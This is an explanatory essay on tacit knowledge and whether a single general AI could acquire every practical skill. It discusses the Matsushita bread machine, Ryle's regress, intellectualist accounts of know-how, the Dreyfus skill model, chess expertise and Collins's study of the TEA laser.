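# Whether one general intelligence could master every kind of practical and tacit knowledge

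## The question and the terms it needs

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people show in what they do but have not put into words, or cannot. Examples include a baker's feel for dough, a nurse's way of calming a frightened patient, and a foreman's sense of how one particular factory runs. Philosophers, sociologists and management scholars have argued since the mid-twentieth century over how much of it anyone could write down. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises the further question of whether a single system could acquire all of it, including every craft and every local knack.

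### A baker and a machine

Much of the argument about writing tacit knowledge down has centred on the Home Bakery, the first fully automatic home bread-making machine, which the Japanese firm Matsushita Electric Industrial began selling in 1987. An early prototype made poor bread, and its designers could not work out why. Ikuko Tanaka, a software developer on the team, proposed training with the head baker of the Osaka International Hotel, which was known for the best bread in the city. Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi tell the story in their management book *The Knowledge-Creating Company* (1995). *Do we really understand tacit knowledge?* (Tsoukas, 2002) reprints their account at length.

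Tanaka and the baker used the same materials, but their loaves came out quite different, and the baker could not explain why. Tanaka watched, copied and failed repeatedly, and the engineers later came to the hotel to knead as well. Eventually Tanaka noticed that the baker twisted the dough while stretching it. She could not write mechanical specifications, so she gave the engineers the phrase "twisting stretch" and told them to make the propeller turn faster or harder. The engineers put ribs inside the case to hold the dough back as the propeller turned, which stretched it. After a year of trial and error, the team had a design that, by Nonaka and Takeuchi's account, reproduced the baker's technique.

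Nonaka and Takeuchi call this an example of "knowledge conversion". In their theory, Tanaka first learned the baker's tacit knowledge through apprenticeship (socialization) and made it explicit by finding a phrase for it (externalization). The engineers then combined the phrase with what they already knew about machines (combination). A fourth process, internalization, turns explicit knowledge into tacit knowledge, as when someone absorbs written instructions until they become second nature.

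Harry Collins and Rodrigo Ribeiro, in *The bread-making machine* (2007), tested this reading by baking bread with and without a breadmaker and analysing the actions involved in each case. They concluded that the machine mimics only the mechanical side of a few of the baker's actions. The rest of its success comes from other people, whom a master baker would not need. In an ordinary kitchen, somebody has to buy suitable flour, measure it properly, and tell a good loaf from a bad one. They call the breadmaker a "social prosthesis" because, like an artificial limb, it relies on its surroundings to make up for what it lacks.

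Gourlay, in *Conceptualizing knowledge creation*, draws on a distinction from Collins's earlier work to explain why kneading, rather than some other part of the job, went into the machine. Some tasks are machine-like, meaning that there is one way to do them and a description of the movements captures the task. Others require a person to act differently as circumstances change. Bread-making involves both kinds, and kneading is close to machine-like. British bakeries in the 1940s commonly kneaded large batches by machine, while much of the work around the mixer remained a craft.

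Gourlay also doubts the story. Nonaka and Takeuchi credit the twist with making the bread tasty, but Gourlay says taste depends on the ingredients, how the dough matures and the baking, not on kneading. Some other change during that year of tinkering may have fixed the taste, and people often misjudge the reasons for their own success. The twist may well have mattered if the trouble lay in how the machine worked the dough. Nonaka and von Krogh (2009) do put the trouble there in their retelling in *Tacit Knowledge and Knowledge Conversion*, reporting that the prototype could not get enough air and lightness into the mix. Even so, Gourlay argues that the engineers replaced the baker's problem with a different one that a machine could handle, rather than extracting the baker's knowledge, much as aircraft designers did when imitating birds got them nowhere.

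Part of this dispute concerns what should count as "conversion". Nobody denies that Tanaka's two-word phrase was explicit or that it probably helped, but the people it helped had already spent hours kneading dough. Nonaka and Takeuchi themselves report that anyone who had never touched dough found the skill very hard to understand. A phrase that makes sense mainly to people who have kneaded dough falls far short of a full description of the baker's skill. So the strong claim, that the skill itself went into the machine, looks wrong. The weaker claim, that somebody put a useful part of the skill into words and somebody else built that part into the machine, still holds. Nonaka and von Krogh partly accept this. They treat tacit and explicit knowledge as a continuum, and they grant that most details of a person's bodily skills are inaccessible to consciousness.

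### What the words mean

Explicit knowledge is knowledge in the form of words, rules, formulas or diagrams that another person can use. The manual that came with the Home Bakery is an example. The term "tacit knowledge" comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who summed up the idea as "we can know more than we can tell". His standard example is recognising a face. People can pick out a face they know from a million others and say whose it is but, as *Tacit knowledge and its antonyms* (2012) brings out, they usually cannot tell *how* they know.

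Polanyi explained this by the way attention works. In an example that Tsoukas takes from him, someone driving in a nail attends to the nail and relies on the feelings in their palm without focusing on them. If they concentrate on the palm instead, the stroke becomes clumsy, just as a pianist who starts thinking about finger movements loses track of the piece. On this view, people exercise a skill without attending to its components, which is one reason they are bad at listing them.

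The definition leaves unclear whether tacit knowledge is what people *have not* put into words or what they *cannot*. Polanyi held that apprentices learn by imitating a master. *A Toolkit for Travelling Facts* objects that if imitation means copying gestures, somebody could describe or draw them. Polanyi's answer was that a good apprentice also copies things the master does not know about. The Osaka case partly supports both sides. The baker never mentioned the twist, which fits Polanyi's view, but an onlooker saw it and named it, which fits the objection.

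Know-how is knowing how to do something, as opposed to knowing *that* something is true. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle made this contrast famous. Know-how overlaps with tacit knowledge, but some of it can be written down, as when a cook writes a recipe. The underlying idea goes back at least to Aristotle, who in the *Nicomachean Ethics* separated theoretical knowledge, which concerns things that could not be otherwise, from craft, the skill of making things, and from practical wisdom, which is good judgement about how to act.

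An abstraction is a description that leaves out particulars so that it covers many cases. "Twisting stretch" is an abstraction, and so is a recipe. Polanyi's favourite example was a map, which serves for any journey across a city because it describes none in particular. The traveller therefore has to find her own position on it, choose a route, and match that route to the streets. Mondaca (2023) makes a similar point about bread in *La máquina de hacer pan*. Two master bakers may follow the same recipe and turn out different loaves because each has developed a different feel for the work. Even a longer recipe might fall short, Mondaca argues, because we may never identify everything it would have to include.

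A correct and precise abstraction can also be useless to the person with the skill. Polanyi worked out the rule by which a cyclist stays upright. The cyclist steers through a series of curves, and for a given angle of unbalance the curvature κ of each one is inversely proportional to the square of the speed *v*:

κ ∝ 1/*v*²

At half the speed, then, the curve has to be four times as sharp. Most cyclists don't know this, and telling them would hardly help, because the rule leaves out many other things the rider has to cope with. A rule also guides action only once the person using it no longer has to think about it.

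### Four things "subsume" could mean

Suppose someone claims that a sufficiently general intelligence could subsume what the Osaka baker knows. The claim could mean any of the following:

- Stating: putting the skill into words or formulas.
- Deriving: working the skill out from general theory, for instance from the chemistry of flour and the mechanics of dough.
- Learning: acquiring the skill from examples or practice.
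- Holding together: having the skill at expert level in the same system as every other skill.

In the baker's case, Tanaka learned to knead although neither she nor the baker could say anything systematic about it, so a skill can be learned without being stated. The converse is more familiar, since many people own cookbooks that explain how to make bread and still make it badly.

By Mondaca's account, the designers of Matsushita's early models failed because they had only theoretical knowledge of bread-making. Learning succeeded later, when Tanaka saw the twisting stretch and then stated it, rather than deriving it from theory. A cereal chemist, by contrast, might be able to calculate how far a given dough will stretch before it tears, yet bake dense, hard loaves. The chemist's calculation might be entirely right and still not describe anything the baker relies on, as with the cycling formula.

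Even when every skill a project needs has been learned by someone, there may be no one person who holds them all together. The people on the Home Bakery project collectively knew all that it needed, but Tanaka could not draw up the mechanical specifications, the engineers could not knead when they arrived, and nobody expected the baker to design a propeller. A person can also hold several skills together without being able to state them. A hotel cook who bakes, butchers and makes sauces to a professional standard may be unable to explain any of it.

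The claim that one AI could master all domains, where a domain is a field of activity such as baking or surgery, means that a single system could learn every domain and retain them all at once. The system would not have to state what it knows. If it baked as well as the Osaka baker, in the range of conditions the baker can deal with, it would have mastered baking even if neither it nor its makers could say how. It would not have to derive its knowledge from theory either, although theory might turn out to be a useful shortcut.

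For this reason, we can't conclude that no machine could acquire a skill just because nobody can write it down. Apprentices acquire such skills all the time. Nor can we conclude that a single machine could have every skill because several machines have each learned one. A critic can instead question whether a machine could learn the skill at all. The deeper argument in Collins's work, as Mondaca presents it, is that bakers become skilled by living and talking among other bakers, and that a breadmaking machine cannot take part in that life. If this is right about machines in general, it counts against the claim even if someone can put baking into words.

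### Models, training and fine-tuning

A breadmaker carries out steps that its designers chose. Most current AI systems come about in another way. A model, in the sense that matters here, is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers inside it, called parameters. It takes an input, such as a passage of text or a camera image, and computes an output. Training is the process of setting the parameters. In the simplest version a computer feeds the model an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, shifts each parameter slightly in whichever direction reduces the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. If θ stands for the parameters, *L* for the error and η for a small step size, each shift is

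θ ← θ − η∇*L*(θ)

where ∇*L* points in the direction in which the error grows fastest, so that subtracting it moves the model the other way. A language model usually starts by learning to predict the next fragment of a text. Models can also learn from practice, by attempting a task, receiving a score, and becoming more likely to repeat whatever scored well.

Training bears on tacit knowledge because neither version requires anyone to write down a rule for the skill. Hadjimichael and Tsoukas, in *Towards a Better Understanding of Tacit Knowledge in Organizations*, note that machines now carry out complex tasks that people originally thought required tacit knowledge. Whether such a machine has the tacit knowledge or gets the same results in another way is a separate question, and the breadmaker example is a reason not to judge this by the results.

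A specialist system is one built or trained for a single domain. Hasselberger and Lott (2023), in *Where lies the grail?*, give the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov at chess and could do nothing else. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and other games by playing against itself, which made it broader than Deep Blue but still limited to games. A general-purpose model is a single model trained on broad data and used for many tasks. An early example, OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023), could write computer code, compose rap lyrics about ancient philosophers and pass the bar exam.

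Fine-tuning, which lies between the two, is further training of an existing model on examples from one domain. Because the model's parameters already encode a good deal, fine-tuning typically needs far fewer examples than training from scratch. It also makes it harder to say what counts as one system. If a company fine-tunes one copy of a model on bakery work and another on chest X-rays, each copy may learn one skill without learning the other.

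OpenAI affirms something close to the full claim. Its declared goal, which Hasselberger and Lott quote, is to create "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". The philosopher Barry Smith argues in *LLMs and practical knowledge* (2024) that such a system is impossible, because practical tasks like settling a dispute or managing a company depend on predicting how complex systems will behave, and no body of data can be representative of that behavior.

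## Whether skill comes down to facts or rules

A baker who cannot explain how to make a good loaf may still, in some sense, know many facts about dough. Philosophers called intellectualists think the baker's know-how simply is knowledge of facts, and others disagree. The dispute seems to bear on what a machine could acquire, because it seems a person could write facts down and load them into a computer. If skill consists of something else, it is less obvious what a person would load.

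### Ryle's regress

Ryle (1946), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, attacked what he took to be the standard picture of intelligent action. On that picture, a chess move is clever because the player first considers a proposition, such as a tactical maxim, and then acts on it. (A proposition is what a "that" clause expresses, and it is either true or false.) Ryle's main argument runs roughly as follows:

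1. Suppose that people act intelligently only when they first consult a proposition about how to act.
2. Consulting a proposition is itself something that people do, and they can do it intelligently or stupidly. A chess player may recall a maxim that doesn't fit the position.
3. Stupid consulting would not make the action intelligent, so the person has to consult intelligently.
4. By premise 1, they must then consult a further proposition beforehand, about how to consult the original one.
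5. The same goes for that further consultation, and so on without end.
6. Nobody can complete an endless series of consultations, yet people do act intelligently. So the supposition in premise 1 is false.

Ryle compares this to borrowing, since nobody could get a loan if nobody had any money to begin with. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, makes the same point with instruction manuals. Following a manual takes skill, since the reader has to know what a screwdriver is and how to use one. If every skill needed a manual, there would have to be a manual for reading manuals, and so on. People must therefore be able to exercise at least some skills without instructions.

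Ryle also has an example that doesn't depend on the regress. A clever chess player tells a stupid opponent every rule and maxim he can think of, and the opponent memorises them all. The opponent may still play badly, because he may not think of the right maxim when he needs it, or may not see how it applies. Maxims about when to use the other maxims would only give him more to remember and apply. Ryle makes the same point about logic, borrowing a puzzle from Lewis Carroll. A pupil accepts the premises of an argument but can't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds another premise, that if the premises are true then so is the conclusion. The pupil accepts that too, and still can't see it. He lacks the ability to draw the inference, and learning another truth doesn't give it to him.

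Ryle holds that we can always explain why a skilled person tends to succeed, "in principle, if not in practice". He objects to the idea that the principles come first, because people usually perform well before somebody extracts the principles, as Aristotle did with reasoning.

The regress refutes premise 1, but a modern intellectualist need not accept that premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* recounts Carl Ginet's example of someone who leaves a room knowing that turning the knob and pushing will open the door. They act on this knowledge without the thought crossing their mind. If facts can guide people in this way, know-how could be knowledge of facts that people use without consulting them. Some scholars think Ryle was only arguing against the idea that people must consult the facts they act on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert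 Ryle* objects that the newer intellectualists beg the question against Ryle by describing the mind as containing states that represent facts, a description he never accepted.

Brian Weatherson revived the regress in 2017 without assuming that people consciously consult facts before acting. Remembering to check the blind spot when reversing a car is intelligent, although drivers don't decide to remember. Using the right fact at the right time therefore seems to be an intelligent performance itself. If every such performance requires know-how, and know-how is knowledge of more facts, then using those facts requires further know-how, and the regress starts again. Intellectualists can reply that the timely thought is evidence of the driver's know-how, as rings are evidence of a tree's age, and that know-how doesn't have to guide it. This reply stops the regress but doesn't explain why the clever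 player thinks of the right maxim and the stupid one doesn't, which was the more troubling part of Ryle's case.

### Knowing that this is a way to do it

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson, in *Knowing How* (2001), built the best-known modern version of intellectualism out of grammar. Someone who knows *where* to find an Italian newspaper knows a fact that answers the question of where to find one. Someone who knows *when* the film starts knows that it starts at six, say. Stanley and Williamson see no reason to treat "how" differently. On their analysis:

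A person knows how to do something if and only if they know, of some way of doing it, that it is a way for them to do it.

One way is enough. A person who knows a single recipe for pasta knows how to make pasta.

The analysis has an obvious problem. Suppose Hannah can't ride a bicycle. She watches John ride past, and somebody correctly tells her, "That is a way for you to ride a bicycle." Hannah now knows of a way of riding that it is a way for her to ride, but she would still fall off if she tried.

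Stanley and Williamson reply that a person can grasp the same fact in different ways, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls modes of presentation. *Knowing How and Being Able* (Barker 2024) explains them with Stanley and Williamson's example. John is looking in a mirror, but he thinks it is a window, and he sees a man whose trousers are on fire. He believes that *that man's* trousers are burning but not that *his own* are, although that man is John himself. He will act very differently once he grasps the fact in the first person. Similarly, Hannah has to grasp the fact about cycling under a "practical mode of presentation", and pointing at John is not enough for her to do so.

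Critics have found this either obscure or circular. If a practical grasp can only be described as the grasp of someone who knows how, then the analysis assumes the know-how it was supposed to explain. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that such modes can't adequately solve the problem. Stanley offered another defence in 2011 that does without them. He says that Hannah only knows how she could ride *after training*, and that know-how requires knowing how she could ride in her present physical state. Glick answers with a skilled swimmer who loses her memory of how to swim. She watches a film of herself swimming the day before and learns that this is how she can swim in her present physical state, but she would still drown if somebody threw her into a pool.

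Carlotta Pavese has tried to clarify the practical mode by comparing it to a computer program. A program breaks a task down into the smallest operations that a particular machine can execute and specifies how to combine them. On this proposal, someone grasps a way of swimming practically when they represent it as instructions they can already carry out. When Hannah points at John and thinks of "that way", her thought contains no such instructions. This account is much clearer, but it brings the view considerably closer to Ryle's by including ability, since anyone who grasps a task in Pavese's sense is able to do it. The instructions may also be nothing like sentences, because Pavese includes the representations that the brain uses to control movement, which nobody can recite.

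The grammatical argument also runs into trouble outside English. French and Italian speakers often say that someone "knows to swim", with no word for "how". Russian has a separate verb, *umet'*, and a Russian speaker can say without contradiction that John knows how to play the piano but does not *umet'* to play it. Intellectualists reply that the first half of that sentence means only that John knows how *one* plays the piano. They may be right, but their reply then depends on a distinction between knowing how people in general do something and knowing how to do it oneself. We can't work out from grammar alone what the second kind of knowledge consists of.

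### An amnesic, a coach and a lucky reader

Three kinds of case challenge these views. The most famous concerns a patient known as H.M. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both his temporal lobes to relieve severe epilepsy. The operation left him unable to form lasting memories of new facts or events, though Milner, Corkin and Teuber (1968) reported that his intelligence remained above average.

The psychologist Brenda Milner asked H.M. to trace a line between the two outlines of a star. He could see the star, the pencil and his hand only in a mirror, which makes the hand go the wrong way at first. He did 30 trials over three days, according to AtlanticOER's *Introduction to Memory*. H.M. became faster and made fewer errors, within each day and from one day to the next, yet he did not remember having done the task before. He still had the skill when researchers tested him nearly a year later.

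H.M. got better at mirror drawing without retaining any new facts about it, and many psychologists and philosophers concluded that skill is separate from factual knowledge. But Stanley and Krakauer (2013), in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, point out that the experimenters told H.M. what to do at the start of every session, and that he could not have begun without those instructions. They also cite a study in which Shumita Roy and Norman Park taught amnesic patients to use unfamiliar tools whose purpose nobody could guess by looking. The patients' movements improved over several days, but only because somebody explained the tools to them again each day. We would hardly call someone a skilled tennis player if they had to be told before each match what a racket was for.

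Stanley, a philosopher, and John Krakauer, a neurologist, conclude that a motor skill combines knowledge of what to do with "motor acuity", meaning smoother and less variable movement. The amnesic patients retained their acuity but kept forgetting what to do. On this view, H.M. gained acuity but never acquired a skill.

Stanley and Krakauer are right that H.M. needed the instructions, but the instructions can't explain his improvement. He presumably heard much the same thing on the third day as on the first, yet he drew better on the third. Whatever had changed in between was not a fact he could remember. Stanley and Krakauer accept this, since they say that acuity is not knowledge and that skill involves more than facts. They are left claiming that skill *depends* on facts, which is weaker than claiming that it consists of them. Sports scientists have disagreed about even this weaker claim.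 Toner (2014), in *Knowledge of facts mediate "continuous improvement" in elite sport*, welcomed the argument as a serious challenge to the idea that skilled athletes don't rely on facts. van Dijk and Bongers (2013), in *Knowledge and skill*, thought the argument contradicted itself, because it treats knowledge and skill as different kinds of thing in order to show that one depends on the other.

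The second case seems to support intellectualists instead. Pat has taught ski stunts for twenty years and is the most sought-after instructor in the business. Some of Pat's students have won international medals, but Pat has never been able to do the stunts. When John Bengson, Marc Moffett and Jennifer Wright described Pat to 190 people, 81% judged that Pat knows how to do the stunts but can't do them. If people can know how to do something they can't do, then know-how isn't an ability, and the natural alternative is that it's knowledge of facts.

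Barker argues that Stanley and Williamson's own analysis doesn't support this verdict, because it requires Pat to know a way *for Pat* to do the stunts. If the only obstacle is broken skis, there may be such a way, but then Pat has the ability and lacks only the equipment. If the obstacle is severe arthritis, Pat lacks the ability, but then there doesn't seem to be a way for Pat to do the stunts either. Pat knows how *one* does them, or how the students could. Barker concludes that both sides should accept that know-how, in the sense they are arguing about, requires ability. This leaves open whether ability is enough for know-how.

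Knowing how to do something probably isn't the same as being able to do it, at least if "ability" just means reliably bringing something about. In Katherine Hawley's example, Susie wants to annoy Joe and thinks her smoking will do it. Joe doesn't mind the smoke, but he can't stand the way she taps on the cigarette packet, which she does without noticing. Susie annoys Joe every time she tries, but she doesn't know how to annoy him.

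Barker's argument about the coach seems right to me. The survey shows that people use "knows how" for two different things, and both uses are legitimate. Even so, a coach like Pat has explicit knowledge that many champions lack, and it helps other people improve.

The third case involves luck. Charlie wants to change a light bulb but knows almost nothing about light fittings. He looks it up in a manual, finds correct instructions and understands them perfectly. He doesn't know that a disgruntled author filled most of the manual with misleading instructions, and that he happened on one of the few good pages. Philosophers generally deny that a belief counts as knowledge if it is true only by this sort of luck. Yuri Cath, who invented the case, says that Charlie still knows how to change a bulb. If Cath is right, know-how is compatible with a kind of luck that rules out factual knowledge, so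 the two can't be the same thing.

Intellectualists have two replies. The first is that people generally tolerate luck when they say that someone knows an answer. Suppose a teacher hands each child a slip of paper naming a city, and only one slip says "Vienna". It seems natural to say that the child with that slip knows the capital of Austria, though the child was merely lucky. The second reply is that luck does undermine know-how. Someone who defuses a bomb by happening to cut the right wire didn't defuse it intentionally, and didn't know how to. *Epistemic Luck, Knowledge-How, and Intentional Action* (Pavese, Henne and Beddor, 2023) describes several cases in which luck seems to undermine both know-how and intentional action, and reports experiments in which people's judgements agree. An earlier experiment, by Adam Carter, Duncan Pritchard and Joshua Shepherd in 2019, had given mixed results.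 The newer findings help the intellectualists, but they concern when people are willing to say "knows how", and Charlie will succeed in changing the bulb whether or not we say it of him.

### Dreyfus on leaving the rules behind

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a bolder claim than Ryle's. Ryle thought that principles govern a skilled performance even if the performer never recites them. Dreyfus thought that experts have no use for the principles at all. He and his brother Stuart, an engineer, set out a model of how adults acquire skills in a 1980 report for the US Air Force. In the version they gave in *Mind over Machine* (1986), it has five stages, which they illustrate with driving:

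1. A novice follows rules about features that anyone can pick out, such as changing gear when the speedometer reaches a certain number.
2. An advanced beginner also uses cues that take experience to recognise, such as the sound of a straining engine.
3. A competent driver faces too many cues to attend to, and copes by choosing a goal, which settles what to look for. Having made the choice, the driver also feels responsible for how it turns out.
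4. A proficient driver sees at once what matters, for example that the car is going too fast for a wet bend, but still has to decide whether to brake or just ease off the accelerator.
5. An expert sees what to do as well, and the foot comes off the pedal without any decision.

According to the Dreyfus brothers, an expert distinguishes thousands of special cases. "The expert is simply not following any rules!" they wrote, in a passage that Stanley and Krakauer quote. Dreyfus compares the idea that experts still unconsciously follow the novice's rules to supposing that a child who has learned to cycle must be using invisible training wheels.

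Dreyfus concluded from this that AI programs built on facts and rules could not produce everyday competence. In the decades when he wrote his main attacks, most AI researchers built such programs, writing down facts and rules as symbols and having a computer reason with them. Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that this gave the computer no way of telling what was relevant. A program for betting on horses could take into account each horse's age, past results and jockey's record. But a horse might be allergic to a plant growing by the track, or the jockey might have just quarrelled with the owner, and either could decide the race. No list of such factors is ever complete. The programmer could add rules about which facts matter when, but those rules would also have exceptions that depend on the situation, and the program would need further rules to spot them.

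This closely resembles Ryle's regress, with "which rule applies here?" in place of "how should I consult this rule?". Daniel Dennett illustrated the difficulty in 1984 with an imaginary robot whose spare battery is in a room with a bomb. The robot pulls out the wagon holding the battery. It knows that the bomb is on the wagon too, but fails to work out that the bomb will come out with the battery. Its designers build a second robot that works out the side effects of its actions, but the bomb goes off while it is proving that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot sorts the relevant consequences from the irrelevant ones, and the bomb goes off while it is still listing the ones to ignore.

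People don't usually get stuck like this. Dreyfus thought this was because they never start from neutral facts. They have bodies, needs and a culture, so some things already stand out as important before they begin to reason. He may be right, but the argument only counts against programs that need someone to specify in advance what could matter. It has much less force where the possibilities are fixed, as in chess, where Deep Blue beat Kasparov without anything like an expert's intuition. In some other fields, written rules and simple formulas do as well as experts or better. A neural network adjusts itself in response to examples and doesn't need a programmer to list the relevant features, so at least this form of the argument doesn't apply to it.

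### What chess masters remember

Some of the best evidence that experts recognise situations comes from chess. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon tested a master, a strong club player and a beginner. Each looked for five seconds at a position from the middle of a real game, with about 25 pieces, and then tried to rebuild it from memory. On the first attempt the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player about 8 and the beginner about 4.

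Chase and Simon then scattered the pieces at random. The master's advantage vanished, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions. So the master did not have a better memory in general. Chase and Simon proposed that masters see a position as a handful of familiar groups, or "chunks", such as a castled king with the pawns in front of it. This fitted the players' timing, since they put down several related pieces in quick succession and then paused before the next group. Simon and others later estimated that a master knows tens of thousands of such patterns.

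The experiment had only one player at each level, and one of its results needs correcting. Fernand Gobet and Simon pooled later studies in 1996 and found that strong players have a small advantage even on random boards, perhaps because a few familiar patterns turn up by chance. The large advantage on real positions has held up well.

Dreyfus could welcome this result, since it suggests that a master responds to a vast number of special cases rather than applying a few general maxims. Simon, who helped found the kind of AI that Dreyfus attacked, read it differently. He held that each pattern in memory is linked to a plausible move, which comes to mind when the master recognises the pattern. "If you see this pattern, consider that move" is a rule, though a very specific one, and the master has tens of thousands of them. The experiment doesn't show which reading is right, because it measures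 what players remember and not how they choose a move. It does show why a master might fail to state what he knows even if it consists entirely of rules, since there would be too many to recite and most of the patterns have no names.

Dreyfus objected that a stock of facts can't explain how experts handle situations they have never met. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a different answer to him, from Stanley and Williamson. In 2017 they responded to the objection by no longer identifying skill with knowledge the expert already has. They now say that a skill is a disposition to *acquire* the right knowledge as the need arises. For example, a skilled sailor meeting an unfamiliar squall comes to know what to do in it. This addresses unfamiliar situations but doesn't explain the disposition itself, which is what interested Ryle and Dreyfus.

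### Whether experts think while they perform

The philosopher John McDowell also disputed Dreyfus's picture of the expert. McDowell holds that human perception and action involve concepts throughout, a view Dreyfus criticized as "the myth of the mental" in a 2005 address. Dreyfus cited Chuck Knoblauch, a New York Yankees baseball player who became unable to make the easy throw to first base but could still make difficult throws when he had no time to think. Dreyfus took this to show that thinking about a skilled action destroys it.

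McDowell replied in 2007 that Dreyfus had confused using concepts with standing back and reflecting. A person who catches a frisbee is carrying out the idea of catching it, and doesn't need to think separately about how to move each finger or say anything to themselves. If asked what they are doing, they can answer straight away, and McDowell thinks this is because the concept was already involved in the catch. Dwelling on the parts of a throw may well ruin it, as in Knoblauch's case, but that is not evidence about whether concepts were involved when the throw went well.

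Dreyfus answered that when someone is fully absorbed in an activity, even this background concept drops out and returns only when something goes wrong or someone asks a question. It is hard to see what could settle the matter. Both sides accept that a ready answer shows the person can describe the action in concepts. A dog can also catch a frisbee but can't answer questions about it, so the catch alone doesn't require whatever enables a person to answer. McDowell holds that the human catch is nevertheless a different kind of act.

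Whether experts consciously think while performing is a separate question that researchers can test. Sian Beilock and colleagues (2002) had experienced footballers dribble a ball through a row of cones while either keeping track of which side of the foot had last touched the ball or listening for a particular word on a recording. The experienced players were slower when they attended to their feet. Novices did better that way, and so did the experienced players when they used their weaker foot. Many psychologists explain choking under pressure similarly, saying that anxiety draws performers' attention to movements that would otherwise run smoothly.

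Barbara Montero, a philosopher who used to be a professional ballet dancer, disputes this reading in *Thought in Action* (2016). Skilled footballers don't normally ask themselves which side of the foot last touched the ball. An experiment that makes them do so shows that an unfamiliar and unhelpful kind of attention gets in the way, but not whether their usual kind does any harm. She also draws on reports from dancers, athletes and musicians, who often describe thinking hard during a performance about timing, the next phrase, or something they have been trying to improve. Elite freestyle skiers interviewed by Gunn Nyberg, for example, described keeping track of how fast they were rotating in mid-air and judging whether they needed to adjust.

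Such reports are open to doubt, since people are often wrong about how they do things. Chess offers firmer evidence on both sides. The Dreyfus brothers had an international master, Julio Kaplan, play at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at about one per second. He more than held his own against a slightly weaker master, so he evidently kept much of his skill without much deliberate thought. But in 2003 Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst found that grandmasters made more serious mistakes in rapid games than in games at the normal, slower pace. The extra time helped, so experts must gain something from thinking.

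The "mesh" theory of Wayne Christensen, John Sutton and Doris McIlwain is probably the most sensible account. Automatic processes handle much of the fine detail, while the performer deliberately keeps track of the situation and adjusts their aims, especially when things get difficult. On this account, experts stop needing the novice's rules, as Dreyfus argued, but they still think while they perform, which he denied.

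### What this leaves open about machines

Even if the intellectualists are right that know-how is knowledge of facts, it doesn't follow that anyone can write those facts down. Stanley and Krakauer describe a punch-drunk boxer who is good at fighting left-handers but can't explain how. He can put up his fists and say, "This is how you fight a southpaw." They count this as knowledge of a fact, and perhaps it is, but "this" refers to what he is demonstrating, so someone who read a transcript without seeing him would learn nothing about how to fight one.

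Skilled people would deny some facts of this kind. When ball players catch a ball, their eyes jump ahead to where it is about to be, but the players believe they watch it the whole way. Some intellectualists say the players must, in another sense, also believe the truth, because they act on it so successfully. A programmer who interviewed them and wrote down their answers would still end up with a false rule. So even if every skill consists entirely of knowing facts, intellectualism doesn't support the idea that experts could dictate their skills to a machine.

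If Ryle is right instead, and know-how is a kind of ability, nothing in his view limits abilities to human beings. His regress arises only for something that needs a further instruction for every instruction it follows. Computers run on instructions, but they don't need a further one each time, because at the lowest level their circuits simply carry out an operation, just as a person at some point simply grips the racket.

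Smith draws a more pessimistic lesson from the same tradition. Following Polanyi, he holds that explicit reasoning rests on a "seedbed" of practical knowledge. He concludes that AI models built on a purely rational and discursive conception of knowledge won't come close to matching how people adapt spontaneously to many contextual clues at once. That may well be true of such models, and Dreyfus made roughly the same point about the programs of the 1960s and 1970s. But a model that learns from examples or practice isn't built on that conception, so extending the conclusion to it would require a further argument about what learning can and can't achieve.

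One of Smith's examples shows how separate these questions are. English speakers effortlessly pronounce the "th" in "this" with the voice and the "th" in "thing" without it, though few are aware of any difference. A phonetician can state the difference in a sentence, and speech software produces both sounds correctly. Neither required first deciding whether an ordinary speaker's command of "th" is knowledge of a fact.

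## Three reasons why knowledge goes unsaid

Most English speakers can't explain the difference between the two "th" sounds because they have never noticed it. A laboratory may keep quiet about its apparatus because a rival is asking. Either way the learner hears nothing, but the obstacles are different, and a machine might get past one and not the other. Harry Collins, the sociologist who studied the breadmaker, sorted the obstacles into three kinds in his book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010):

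- Relational tacit knowledge goes unsaid because of how people stand to one another. They keep secrets, for instance, or don't realise what somebody else needs to hear.
- Somatic tacit knowledge goes unsaid because of the limits of human bodies and brains, as in balancing on a bicycle.
- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people acquire it by taking part in that society.

In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins says that people could in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit but, "as far as we can foresee", not collective knowledge. He also warns against assigning a whole craft to one kind of knowledge, since most skills involve all three.

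### Lasers and banister rails

In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) followed laboratories trying to build a new type of laser, the TEA ("transversely excited atmospheric") laser. It produces its beam from carbon dioxide at ordinary air pressure, which is difficult because electricity tends to arc through gas at that pressure instead of spreading evenly. A Canadian defence laboratory announced a working model in early 1970, and by the summer of 1971 Collins had found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to.

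Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had sent people to see one, telephoned its builders, or gained a staff member who already knew how to make one.

Some knowledge goes unsaid because scientists keep it secret. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory said that an article shows you have done something but gives "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Some hosts kept secrets more subtly, by answering visitors' questions truthfully but volunteering nothing. A visitor who didn't know which details mattered didn't know what to ask.

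In other cases the experts themselves didn't know what mattered, and weren't hiding anything. One laboratory passed on the equations for the shape of its electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One group found this impossible, but two others succeeded with cruder electrodes, one by filing them roughly to shape and the other, an American group, by using lengths of aluminium banister rail.

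Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, describe a similar problem with a wire in a laser. The circuit diagram showed a capacitor, about the size of a car battery, connected to the top electrode. Builders who had only the diagram stood the capacitor on the bench. The wire was then so long that it had too much inductance (resistance to sudden changes in current), and the laser failed. Builders who had spent time with a successful group mounted the capacitor upside down just above the electrode, as that group did, often without knowing why. Physicists later understood the reason, and then anyone could write it down.

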